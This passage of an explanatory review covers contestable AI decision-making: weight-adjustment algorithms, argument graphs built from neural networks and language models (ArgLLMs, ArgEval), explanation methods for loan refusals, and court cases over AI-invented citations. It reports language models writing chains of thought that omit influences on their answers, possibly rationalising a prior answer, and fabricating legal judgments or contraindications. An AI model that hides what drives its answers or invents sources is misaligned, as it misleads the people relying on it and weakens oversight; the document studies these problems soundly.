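LOAN is now at 0.502, and the bank lends. She had complained that the bank gave too little weight to parental leave, but the algorithm made its largest change to a weight she never disputed, making career breaks matter less for everyone. If the bank kept the new weights, an applicant with an unexplained gap and an income score of 0.5 would also go from refusal to approval. Raising only LEAVE's weight, to two thirds, would have met her complaint, brought LOAN to exactly 0.5, and left that other applicant's result unchanged.

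The method does not check whether the requested strength is justified. LOAN's attainable range is 0.2 to 0.7 even without LEAVE, so the algorithm could have produced an approval before the applicant gave any reason. Setting the weights of BREAK's attack and INCOME's support to 0 would also return LOAN to its base score of 0.5, and the bank would then lend while ignoring every reason for and against. A manager who wanted to refuse the applicant could use the same algorithm with a target of 0.2. This hardly matters for a film recommendation, because the weights are supposed to express the user's taste. In a loan dispute, someone still has to judge whether the new weights are better than the old ones, and the attributions only show which weights the outcome depends on.

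### Tests on artificial frameworks

Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated frameworks without loops. The first set resembled recommender systems, with 10 to 100 arguments and about as many relations. For each size, they generated 100 frameworks with random base scores and weights, and applied quadratic energy, the restricted Euler-based semantics and DF-QuAD to each. The algorithm reached every target within four attempts, and the average runtime stayed under 1.5 seconds for every size and semantics.

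The targets were fairly undemanding, however. Each was the midpoint of the attainable range, so the tests give little information about requests near the limits. The way Yin and colleagues generated relations also implies that in roughly one framework in seven, the chosen argument would by chance have no attackers or supporters. Its only attainable strength would be its base score, so it would already meet the target and no search would be needed.

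The second set had the layered shape of small neural networks. The largest had 65 arguments and, when fully connected, 904 relations. Yin and colleagues generated 100 frameworks for each of three structures and ten levels of density, and used the MLP-based semantics. The algorithm again reached every target, and only one of the 3,000 frameworks needed a second attempt. The highest average runtime was 12.5 seconds on a desktop computer. These results suggest the search can handle many more relations than a loan decision would involve. They do not show that it can repair a working neural network, because the scores and weights were random rather than learned from data.

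A bank would also need weights that suit many applicants at once. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* calls the method local because it adjusts one output for one input. As future work, Yin and colleagues propose searching for a single set of weights that satisfies as many desired results as possible across different cases. The bank could then require that any change made for this applicant not overturn the refusal of people with unexplained gaps.

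Neither experiment involved human participants. Yin and colleagues leave the question of whether users can understand the attributions and act on them to future research. The applicant would have to work out from a figure of 0.15 that her leave was worth arguing about, and then find a reason why it should count for more.

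## Can argumentation make neural networks and language models contestable?

People can dispute the arguments in a framework because they are written down, but many decision systems learn from data without anyone writing down the reasons they use. One way to apply argumentation to such a system is to translate a trained neural network into an argument graph that describes how the network reaches its decisions, though the network still makes them. Another way is to have a language model write the arguments in the graph and let a fixed rule compute the decision from them.

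An objection takes effect as soon as someone enters it into a graph that produces the decision. If the graph only describes a network, someone also has to change the network to reflect the objection before any decision changes.

### Reading a network as an argument graph

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, sums the results, and adds a constant called its bias. It then converts the total, z, into its activation, a value between 0 and 1, using the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

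Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that such a network is already a QBAF with edge weights:

- Each neuron is an argument.
- A connection with a positive weight is a support, and one with a negative weight is an attack.
- A neuron with bias b has a base score of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ). An input's base score is its own value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

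Under the MLP-based semantics, each argument's final strength equals its neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with a bias of −0.4 becomes an argument with a base score of 0.40. If its only supporter has strength 0.5 and the connection has weight 2, the total is −0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and both the activation and the strength are 0.65.

The translation is exact, but Potyka did not expect it to make networks much easier to understand, because they are too large and densely connected. Two 100-neuron hidden layers have 10,000 attacks and supports between them. He saw more promise in combining small hand-built graphs with trained networks, and in learning a graph's scores and weights from data.

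Besides size, another obstacle is that nobody can send evidence against an argument such as "Layer 2 Neuron 3", because a neuron in a hidden layer becomes an argument with a strength but no claim. The arguments in earlier examples contained claims, such as that parental leave is an ordinary interruption.

### What a smaller graph loses

An explanation can match a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. In *SpArX* (2023), Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni tried to keep the explanation close to the network's mechanics while making it small enough to read. Their method groups hidden neurons that have similar activations, merges each group into one neuron by averaging the biases and weights, and translates the smaller network into a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). A user can then see which arguments attack or support one another, or view word clouds of the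 input features that matter most to each argument.

In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* (2025), Peacock, Mansi and colleagues measured what the merging loses. They used four standard datasets covering irises, diabetes, breast cancer and COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. For each network, they scored how much each argument, attack and support influenced the output, and compared the scores before and after merging.

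The scores of arguments were fairly stable. With a 50% reduction, 64% to 73% of the ten most influential arguments stayed in the top ten. The scores of attacks and supports were much less stable. Even with a 20% reduction, 25% to 31% of the ten most influential attacks and supports stayed in the top ten. That share rose to between 28% and 62% with an 80% reduction, but the rise may be an artefact, because any given attack or support is more likely to make the top ten when few remain.

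A small example in the same paper suggests why. A network for identifying irises has five hidden neurons, two of which are strongly active for a particular flower, with values of 0.83 and 1.00. After merging, only two hidden arguments remain, with strengths of 0.01 and 0.0001. Arguments this weak can pass on hardly any attack or support, yet the three outputs are almost unchanged. The smaller graph reaches the same answer in a different way, so a person who objected to one of its steps might be objecting to something the network never did. *ILLC* (2025) proposes compressing the network one layer at a time to preserve more of its structure.

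Peacock and colleagues also tested whether a correction found on the small graph would work in the full network. They used Yin and colleagues' algorithm to find edge weights that gave an output the desired strength, then divided each weight equally among the original connections that had been merged. The full network reached the desired strength in only 2% to 21% of cases, depending on the dataset and the degree of merging. It moved closer in at least 80% of cases, so the small graph's weights were a useful starting point for searching the full network. For networks with more than 500 connections, starting there shortened the search by 43% to 87% when the merging was heaviest.

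Even when the search succeeds, the altered network may classify other inputs poorly. In the iris example, the search reduces the weights of five connections from between 6 and 13 to between 0 and 1. Changes that large may erase most of what the network learned about other flowers. Peacock and colleagues measured how often the changes reached their target and how long the search took, but not how well the altered network classified anything else.

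### Letting the arguments produce the verdict

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model build the graph from which the verdict follows. Their systems, called ArgLLMs, judge whether a claim is true or false:

1. The language model writes an argument for the claim and an argument against it. It may then do the same for each of those arguments.
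2. The model gives each argument a base score, by stating how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The language model Mixtral classified it as false, both when asked directly and after reasoning step by step. When used as an ArgLLM, Mixtral scored a supporting argument at 0.85 and an attacking argument at 0.70. This gave the claim a final score of 0.75, which counts as true.

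The claim also needs a base score, and Freedman and colleagues tried both a neutral 0.5 and a score from the language model. In the Kepler example, the neutral score would have given 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575. Under DF-QuAD, a result of 0.75 means the claim started at about 0.7, so it would have counted as true without any arguments.

The main experiments used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim contains common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on all three and an eighth, GPT-4o, on MedClaim alone. The table averages their accuracy figures across the models, for ArgLLMs with one argument on each side:

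| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.4% | 66.4% | 63.5% |
| Model's stated confidence | 72.4% | 65.4% | 62.0% |
| Chain of thought | 74.3% | 67.7% | 65.1% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | 66.6% | 59.6% | 57.5% |
| ArgLLM, model scores the claim | 73.6% | 66.1% | 61.3% |

A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before answering. Freedman and colleagues describe ArgLLMs and chain of thought as comparable in accuracy. That is fair for the better ArgLLM, although chain of thought was more accurate in 17 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to current models' accuracy.

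The bottom two rows are more revealing. When the verdict depended only on the arguments, accuracy fell by six points on average. When the model also scored the claim, ArgLLMs were right 66.7% of the time, compared with 66.4% for asking the model how confident it was, so the arguments added almost nothing to the accuracy of the model's own opinion. Adding a second layer of arguments lowered the average to 66.0%.

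ArgLLMs respond predictably to challenges, whereas someone who argues with a chatbot has no assurance that a good objection will push the answer in the right direction. Freedman and colleagues call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if odd. They prove that under DF-QuAD, adding a pro argument or raising its base score never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same with a con argument never raises it. In one example from StrategyClaim, Mixtral wrongly labelled a claim false. A user noticed a fallacy in the attacking argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true.

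Freedman and colleagues write in their introduction that changing the framework will have a measurable effect on the output, but the result they prove for DF-QuAD also allows no effect. This guarantee also covers bad objections, since a user who raises the score of a false argument will move the verdict as reliably as one who raises the score of a true argument.

Later systems give users more to check. ArgRAG, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches outside sources and passes the results to the language model. According to *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, ArgRAG builds QBAFs from this material to judge whether claims are valid and, unlike ArgLLMs, allows arguments to form loops. A user can compare an argument with its source instead of relying on the model's memory. MArgE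 combines arguments from several language models to reduce the effect of any one model's fabrications. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) is an interactive system for argumentative reasoning with language models.

### Corrections that carry over to later cases

A correction to an ArgLLM applies only to the claim under discussion. If the user who spotted the fallacy asks about a similar claim, the model generates new arguments and may repeat the mistake. ArgEval, the treatment recommender for glioblastoma, avoids this by generating its arguments before it receives any patient's data.

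Its developers, Dejl, Williams and Toni, first selected the relevant pages from four sets of clinical guidelines by hand and divided them into 67 passages. A language model listed 179 treatments mentioned in these passages. The developers kept nine that appeared in at least three of the four sets and were not combinations of other treatments. An oncologist confirmed that the list covered the most common options, along with some less relevant ones.

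The language model then wrote arguments for and against each treatment, gave each argument a base score, and stated when it applies. One argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves an eloquent part of the brain (one that controls a function such as speech or movement) or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which measures how well patients manage everyday activities. The model translated each condition into a form that a program can check.

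A language model extracts the relevant facts, such as age and tumour location, from a patient's description. A program then removes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet, along with any arguments that depend on it, and computes the treatment's score with DF-QuAD. Because all patients share the same general framework, changing an argument in it affects every later patient to whom that argument applies.

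To test the system, the developers combined four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and both sexes. This gave 360 artificial patients, each with a short written description. An algorithm that the oncologist had helped to design and had reviewed labelled each of the nine treatments for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which made 3,240 labels in all. The developers compared ArgEval with plain language models that read the same guidelines, and with ArgLLMs-O, a version of ArgLLMs adapted to choose among treatments. They ran eight variants of ArgEval on each of two language models. The table shows the share of scores that matched the labels:

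| System | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ArgLLMs-O, best variant | 0.868 | 0.862 |
| ArgEval, best variant | 0.849 | 0.882 |
| ArgEval, average | 0.674 | 0.788 |
| ArgEval, worst variant | 0.443 | 0.628 |

ArgEval achieved the highest result, 0.882, but this was the best of 16 attempts on the same patients. A hospital would have to choose a variant without knowing the answers, and the average variant did much worse than a plain model. The developers suggest that ArgEval is so sensitive to its settings because a fault in the general framework, like a correction to it, affects every patient. However, ArgEval took much less computation to run. Even the variant that generated the most text produced less than half as much as the plain model that generated the least.

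Variants in which the language model set the treatment's starting score did particularly badly, averaging 0.66 against 0.81 for those that started it at 0.5. In the ArgLLM experiments, having the model score the claim had helped. The difference makes sense because an ArgLLM scores the specific claim it has to judge, while ArgEval scores a treatment in general, before it has any information about the patient.

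The match rate is also a lenient measure. A score of 0.5 or more matches "recommended", one from 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and one of 0.5 or less matches "not recommended". If those limits are inclusive, a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would match every label. Treatments that start at 0.5 and have no applicable arguments stay there, so the measure may favour the neutral variants. It is harder to do well this way on a separate measure of whether treatments are ranked in the right order.

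### One patient, two corrections

The developers then tried correcting a middling variant, which used gpt-oss-20b and had a match rate of 0.801. They chose one patient for whom it had correctly recommended a short course of radiotherapy totalling 40 gray. But it had also ranked a 60-gray course and surgery, both unsuitable, above temozolomide, a suitable drug.

The framework for the 60-gray course already contained two sound arguments that older patients usually do better with the lower dose, but four arguments that the treatment suits patients in good general condition outweighed them. The developers raised the scores of the two opposing arguments and lowered those of the four supporting ones until the treatment's score fell just below 0.5.

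The framework correctly listed reasons not to operate, but the language model did not infer from the patient's description that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The developers left the arguments about surgery unchanged and clarified the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract. After both corrections, all nine recommendations for this patient were right.

Across all 360 patients, the match rate rose from 0.801 to 0.878, or about 250 more correct labels out of 3,240. The variant then did about as well as the plain model, with roughly three more correct labels. Its score for ranking treatments also rose, from 0.965 to 0.978, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.958 for the plain model.

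This is good evidence that a correction can carry over, but the artificial patients made the test easier. A third of them had a tumour in the thalamus and half were 75 or older, so the two corrections were directly relevant to a large part of the test. Real patients vary more. The people who made the corrections had also built the system and could see the right answers.

The case study also did not include a mistaken correction, which would have spread just as far. The developers call a method globally contestable if a challenge to one case can improve its performance on others, though not every challenge has to. A hospital would have to check each proposed change against other cases before accepting it, and decide who may approve changes that affect other patients.

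The error about surgery also shows that a reviewer needs to see the arguments the system removed. When the system wrongly decides that an argument does not apply, it removes the argument from the patient's graph. A doctor shown only the remaining arguments would see a case for surgery with the objections missing. The developers' illustration shows removed arguments with dashed outlines, which would let a doctor ask why one was left out.

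### Faithful by construction?

Freedman and colleagues call the explanations that ArgLLMs provide faithful, and compare an argument graph to a decision tree, whose rules are both the model and its explanation. ArgEval's developers call such explanations "faithful by construction". This is true of the step from arguments to verdict, which depends only on the arguments, the scores and the formula, so anyone who has these can recompute the result by hand.

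But the language model also chooses and scores the arguments, and the graph does not explain how it does either. Mixtral gave no reason for scoring the supporting argument about Kepler at 0.85. Freedman and colleagues instruct the model to give a single score for both how well an argument supports the claim and whether the argument is true. They also instruct it to "err on the side of caution" with moderate scores when it is unsure. A user who sees a score of 0.5 cannot tell whether it reflects doubt about the argument's truth, the argument's irrelevance to the claim, or caution.

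The model might also compute an answer first and then generate arguments to fit it. The accuracy figures are consistent with this, since the arguments improved so little on the model's stated confidence, but they do not prove it. If so, the graph would still show accurately how the verdict was calculated, but the reason for the verdict would be whatever led the model to its initial answer.

A written chain of thought may omit what influenced the model, and the model's answer may not follow from it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues, whom Freedman and colleagues cite, showed that the written steps need not determine the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, produced chains of thought that omitted factors affecting their answers. Barez and colleagues argued in the same year that a chain of thought is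 not enough to explain a model's decision. The ArgEval paper cites both 2025 papers as grounds for using argument graphs instead.

Argumentation ensures that the answer follows from the stated reasons, because the formula calculates the answer from them. It does not stop the model from leaving influences out of those reasons. In ArgEval, both language models ran in reasoning mode, so the arguments and scores came from the kind of model that Chen and colleagues had found to omit such influences.

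The difference still matters to a person who wants to contest a decision. If she points out an error in a chain of thought, the model may rewrite the step and still give the same answer. With a scored argument, she can work out in advance how lowering the score would affect the verdict. However, she still cannot discover an influence that appears in no argument.

Suppose a language model tends to underrate surgery for women. An ArgLLM reads the patient's description before it writes and scores the arguments, so it could give weaker arguments for surgery to a woman without mentioning her sex. Under ArgEval, the arguments and their scores exist before the patient arrives. Her sex could then affect the result only if an argument's condition mentioned it or if it changed how the model extracted the other facts. A reviewer could see the first of these by reading the conditions. The developers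 included sex in the patient descriptions as a detail that should not matter. Comparing the 180 pairs of artificial patients who differ only in sex would directly test whether it affected the results.

A language model that writes the arguments in advance can still have a hidden influence on decisions, because it may misread a guideline or overrate an argument when it builds the framework. But it builds the framework only once, and a hospital can review it before anyone's treatment depends on it. An ArgLLM writes new arguments for every case, so somebody would have to review them case by case.

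### Separating generation from evaluation

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, the 2026 paper that described such systems as not yet fully realised, proposes this division of labour as a general design rule. A language model would generate arguments and the relations between them, and a separate formal solver would determine which arguments are acceptable. Each argument would link to the passage it came from. Whenever a user changed anything, the solver would recompute the whole framework.

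For example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. A doctor adds the argument that the patient has a contraindication, and the solver may then reverse the recommendation. The language model plays no part in this step, so it cannot disregard her argument or generate text that persuades her to drop it.

This separation protects the evaluation from the language model, but the solver still depends on what the model provides. If the model invents a contraindication, the solver will treat it like a real one. The pointers should make inventions easier to catch if somebody follows them. Base scores need separate protection, because a formal solver that uses the model's scores will reproduce the model's biases exactly. Akhtar and Freeman's proposal to have one program write the arguments and another assess them would address part of this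 problem, although two programs built on similar language models could share a bias.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* lists several questions that accuracy tests do not answer: whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working without the system, how easily people can locate a mistake, and whether people and systems together make fewer errors than either alone. The paper also reports that language models do well on single tasks, such as finding the claims in a text, but worse on several in a row, because early errors affect later steps. ArgEval's failure to connect the thalamus with the reasons against surgery was an error of this kind.

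Under the proposal, the language model would also regenerate the framework after a person objects, to satisfy the objection and keep the framework consistent. This could undo some of the protection, because the model could drop or rescore arguments that nobody had disputed. If a doctor added a contraindication, for example, the new framework might omit an earlier warning about dosage. A system could prevent this by leaving undisputed arguments unchanged unless a person approved each edit, but someone would then have to resolve any inconsistencies by hand.

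## When do disclosed reasons give a person grounds to overturn a decision?

Suppose a bank uses an ordinary learned model, with no arguments to edit, and tells a refused applicant truthfully what affected its decision. This helps her contest the refusal only if the explanation gives her some reason to think that the refusal was wrong. Three popular methods produce explanations by observing how a model responds to altered inputs:

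- A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the person's data that would have changed the decision, such as an income $5,000 higher.
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the person's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Each weight shows whether a feature raises or lowers the model's estimate for cases like theirs.
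- Anchors looks for a rule, such as "a long loan and an empty current account", under which the model almost always makes the same decision about similar people.

Many researchers hoped that people would compare such explanations with common sense and spot mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard German credit dataset. Their model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get, so the model seems to have made a mistake.

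This applicant needed the smallest change of all those refused, and the model was right only 68% of the time. Since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, a bank that approved everyone would have been right slightly more often. The example is therefore weak evidence of how often such oddities occur in real lending. Freiesleben and colleagues use it to argue that even a clear clash with common sense does not justify reversing the refusal.

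### Correct by which standard?

They compare a bank's decision with two standards of correctness. Let τ be the lowest probability of repayment the bank will accept.

- The normatively correct decision is to lend if the applicant would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to lend if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability of repayment for people with features x.
- The actual decision is to lend if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data the bank holds, which may contain errors.

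Suppose τ is 0.8, and 70% of people with records like the applicant's repay their loans. Refusing her is then epistemically correct, but normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. When the bank decides, nobody can know whether she would repay, so a lender that acts on probabilities will make some normatively incorrect decisions even with a perfect model.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

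| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether this person would repay | Neglected evidence that overrules the prediction |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one this person's features warrant | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes an epistemically incorrect decision about some similar case | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with common sense |
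| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability estimate is wrong for some similar case | LIME weights that conflict with common sense |

### Why a clash with common sense proves so little

The argument about the German applicant runs as follows:

1. The model refuses a loan of 1,344 and approves one of 1,382.
2. Two such similar requests deserve the same decision.
3. The model therefore makes a wrong decision about at least one of them.
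4. The explanation does not show which one, and the mistake may be the approval.

The bank could accept every step and conclude that it should refuse both requests.

Freiesleben and colleagues show this with an artificial model. Each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repayment, and the bank should lend when x is at least 0.5. The faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses someone at 0.2 and approves someone at 0.26. Both should be refused, so the person at 0.2 has found a real error in the approval at 0.26, but correcting it would not get her the loan.

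A LIME explanation is even weaker evidence that a decision was wrong. For someone with x = 0.6, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability increases. The estimate is clearly wrong, at 0.8 instead of 0.6, but the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. LIME weights also only approximate the model's behavior, so a person would have to know how closely the weighted sum fits the model before inferring any error from them.

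With Anchors, the conflict is between two rules. Suppose the model refuses 95% of similar people who want long loans, and a common-sense rule is that anyone with large savings should be approved. If more than 5% of similar people have large savings and want long loans, the model must be refusing some of them wrongly. The applicant may not be one of them. If she has large savings and the common-sense rule is correct, her refusal is wrong, but she can show that from the rule alone, without an anchor. The hard part is proving that the rule is correct.

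Common-sense rules have exceptions. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the adult can sign a contract. A very high income can be a bad sign if it comes from volatile self-employment.

### Evidence that warrants reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a bank's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision. One is disagreement among models that the bank has equal reason to trust, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 models by the same procedure, differing only in details such as random starting values. Of these, 60 would refuse an applicant and 40 would approve her. Either 40 or 60 of the models are wrong about her, depending on whether the bank ought to refuse or lend, so a model picked at random had at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

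This minimum cannot exceed 50%, so disagreement alone cannot show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that disagreement may indicate that a case is fundamentally difficult. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), a refused applicant may have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved her, but estimates vary most near the boundary between approval and refusal. Some applicants will be near that boundary however carefully the bank chooses its model. For them, disagreement seems a better reason for a closer look than for automatic approval.

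Disagreement may also be less common than the number of possible models suggests. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that has helped prison staff in Catalonia assess the risk of reoffending since 2009. Using records of about 17,500 releases, Singh and Castillo found that there can be many similarly accurate models without severe disagreement about individuals. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of these models assigns. A bank that followed this policy would lend whenever at least one model approved the loan. It would have to fix the set of models in advance, since adding a model could turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse.

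Incorrect data are a more straightforward ground. A bank might, for example, attach a court judgment to the wrong person because two people share a name. If the applicant proves this and the model approves her with the corrected record, the bank can keep the refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see their data and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs ("what-if" access).

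The remaining kind is overruling evidence, which is information the model never considered that would change the decision if it did. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and a version history of her essay. For the loan applicant, the reason for her career break could be overruling evidence. Suppose a third of people with such gaps were on parental leave, and 90% of those who were on leave repay, compared with 60% of the others. The bank sees only the gap, and people with gaps have an overall repayment rate of 70%, which is below its threshold of 80%. Once the bank knows about her leave, the relevant rate is 90%, and it should lend.

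Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of extra evidence with a proof that decisions based on more information are wrong no more often on average, provided the predictions are optimal. But the proof holds only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a bank lends only when the probability of repayment is above 0.9, and 94 of 100 similar applicants would repay. It lends to all of them and makes six mistakes. New information then divides them into a group of 50 who would all repay and a group of 50 of whom 44 would. The bank now refuses the second group, whose repayment rate is 88%, and makes 44 mistakes. The 44 people wrongly refused are worse off, but the bank is better off by its own standards, because a threshold of 0.9 implies that a bad loan costs nine times as much as a missed good one.

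### Enough for a review or enough for a reversal?

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about counterfactual explanations, although they require only enough evidence to start a review, not to overturn the decision. An error in a neighbouring case might meet this lower standard, particularly if the bank cannot explain why it would approve a larger loan but not a smaller one.

They also consider discrimination, a ground that Freiesleben and colleagues largely leave aside. If an applicant learns that she would have been offered an interview if she had been white, that may be enough for her to demand a review. Her objection is that the employer's system took her race into account at all, so she does not have to prove that she was the best candidate.

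The counterfactual is often only part of the case for overturning a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would also have had to show that his condition lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same score might not.

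Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision. A bank could truthfully tell the loan applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that an unbroken employment record would have secured it too. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call such selection "explanation hacking". Checking every possibility is laborious because features must be tested in combination as well as one at a time. A system might reject a woman of colour who would have been accepted as a white man but not as a white woman or a man of colour. With five suspect features, each with one alternative value, there are 31 combinations to test.

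Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual is rarely enough. They propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from case workers who know the law, the statistics and previous challenges. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or infer private information. They have not tested the proposal, and they leave open how much expense an institution should have to bear.

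### What an argument framework adds

An ordinary model has no input for the reason behind a career break, so the applicant's certificate of parental leave cannot affect its estimate. An argument framework can include the certificate as part of LEAVE's attack on the inference from a gap in employment to a high risk of default.

Huang and Grote give another example with the same structure. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in their example leaves him with too much iron, so we can't infer from his diet that he is short of it. An argumentation framework could represent this objection precisely, but someone would first have to know enough medicine to think of it.

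A framework also does not establish that the evidence is strong enough. By Freiesleben and colleagues' definition, parental leave is overruling evidence only if it raises the probability of repayment above the bank's threshold. In Dung's theory, LEAVE defeats BREAK whenever nobody has answered LEAVE, even if parents who took leave default as often as anyone else with a gap. The bank would have to check its repayment records, which the applicant cannot see, and add what it found to the framework.

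### Who has to prove what?

Freiesleben and colleagues point out that when a person offers overruling evidence, the roles reverse and she must explain why it changes the prediction. A framework can shift that burden to the bank by letting unanswered objections succeed, or back to her by treating undecided cases as refusals. A fair division would require each side to prove what it is in a position to know, so she would document her leave and the bank would produce the repayment figures.

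Some people will make false claims. Suppose the bank accepts any refused applicant's word that a gap was parental leave, and a share q of those who say so are telling the truth. With the figures used above, their overall repayment rate is 0.6 + 0.3q, which is above the threshold of 0.8 only if more than two thirds of them are truthful. If fewer are, the bank has no reason to approve anyone on their word alone, including the honest applicants. Asking for a certificate therefore protects honest applicants as well as the bank, although it is hard on someone whose former employer no longer exists.

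Truthful evidence can also be selective, since an applicant with two gaps may send a certificate for one and not mention the other. Huang and Grote warn that people who understand a model can adjust their circumstances to suit it, and that privileged people are best able to do so. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that only people who would repay try to persuade the bank that they will. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

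Access to evidence seems to matter in practice. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Claimants who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. This gap does not show that access causes success, and Stewart says it is almost certainly due to selection effects. Stewart also classified all the cases alone. In borderline cases, claimants counted as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people with a strong case are more likely to be able to do this.

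### A ground that anyone can check

In a recent Indian case, a company challenged an order without needing access to the institution's data. A customs commissioner in Mumbai had issued the order against Quanta Logistics in August 2026. Joshi, in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments*, reports that the order relied on two Supreme Court judgments that the company said did not exist in any database. The company suggested that an AI system had invented them and asked the customs department for copies, but the department did not supply any. On 30 October the department agreed that the Bombay High Court could quash the order and send the matter back for a fresh decision. eSakal's *AI Hallucination* notes that the court did not find that the commissioner had used AI.

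An earlier ruling by India's Supreme Court is stronger evidence that such a ground can succeed, because the judges checked the citations themselves. Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, found that a customs officer had relied on judgments that did not exist or had fake citations, and on real ones that did not support his conclusions. The court set aside a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees and sent the case to a different officer. It did not consider whether the trader had misdeclared his diamonds, so the trader may still have to pay.

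Unlike the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe, invented citations discredit the stated reasons without suggesting that the outcome was wrong. They are unusually easy to expose because court judgments are public. Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* contrasts such citations with a customs order that relies on an unexplained risk score. An importer cannot look up the score and would have to ask the institution about it, which would help only if the institution had kept the data behind the score and someone with authority could rerun the calculation.

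## Which argument-based systems have been used on real decisions?

Researchers have tested most of the argument-based systems described so far only on benchmarks or invented cases. The clearest exception is a system the Dutch police have used since 2019 to advise people who suspect fraud in an online sale. The table sorts the better-documented systems by how far each has progressed toward real use.

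| System | Stage | Purpose | Who can dispute what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch police fraud intake | In use | Advises people whether to report online trade fraud | The person reporting can correct facts and ignore the advice |
| Dutch police web shop classifier | Between development and use | Judges whether a shop is fraudulent | Police analysts can correct facts and add factors |
| CONSULT | Piloted | Helps stroke patients manage their treatment | Patients can state preferences |
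| Hunter and Williams's method | Prototype | Combines the results of clinical trials | Users can change the ranking of outcomes |
| ArgEval | Prototype | Recommends treatments for brain cancer | Users can change arguments and scores |
| Algocate | Prototype | Tests decisions against norms | Decision subjects can challenge a decision |

### From a citizen's report to a conclusion

Security Management's *Hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*, a Dutch news article on the launch, explains that the police wanted help because they received 42,000 reports of trade fraud a year, about 10,000 of which turned out not to describe a crime. For example, dozens of people had reported a shop that sold air conditioners during a heatwave and could not deliver them because its supplier in China had let it down. The shop had broken its contracts but had not deceived anyone, so its customers needed legal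 advice rather than a police investigation.

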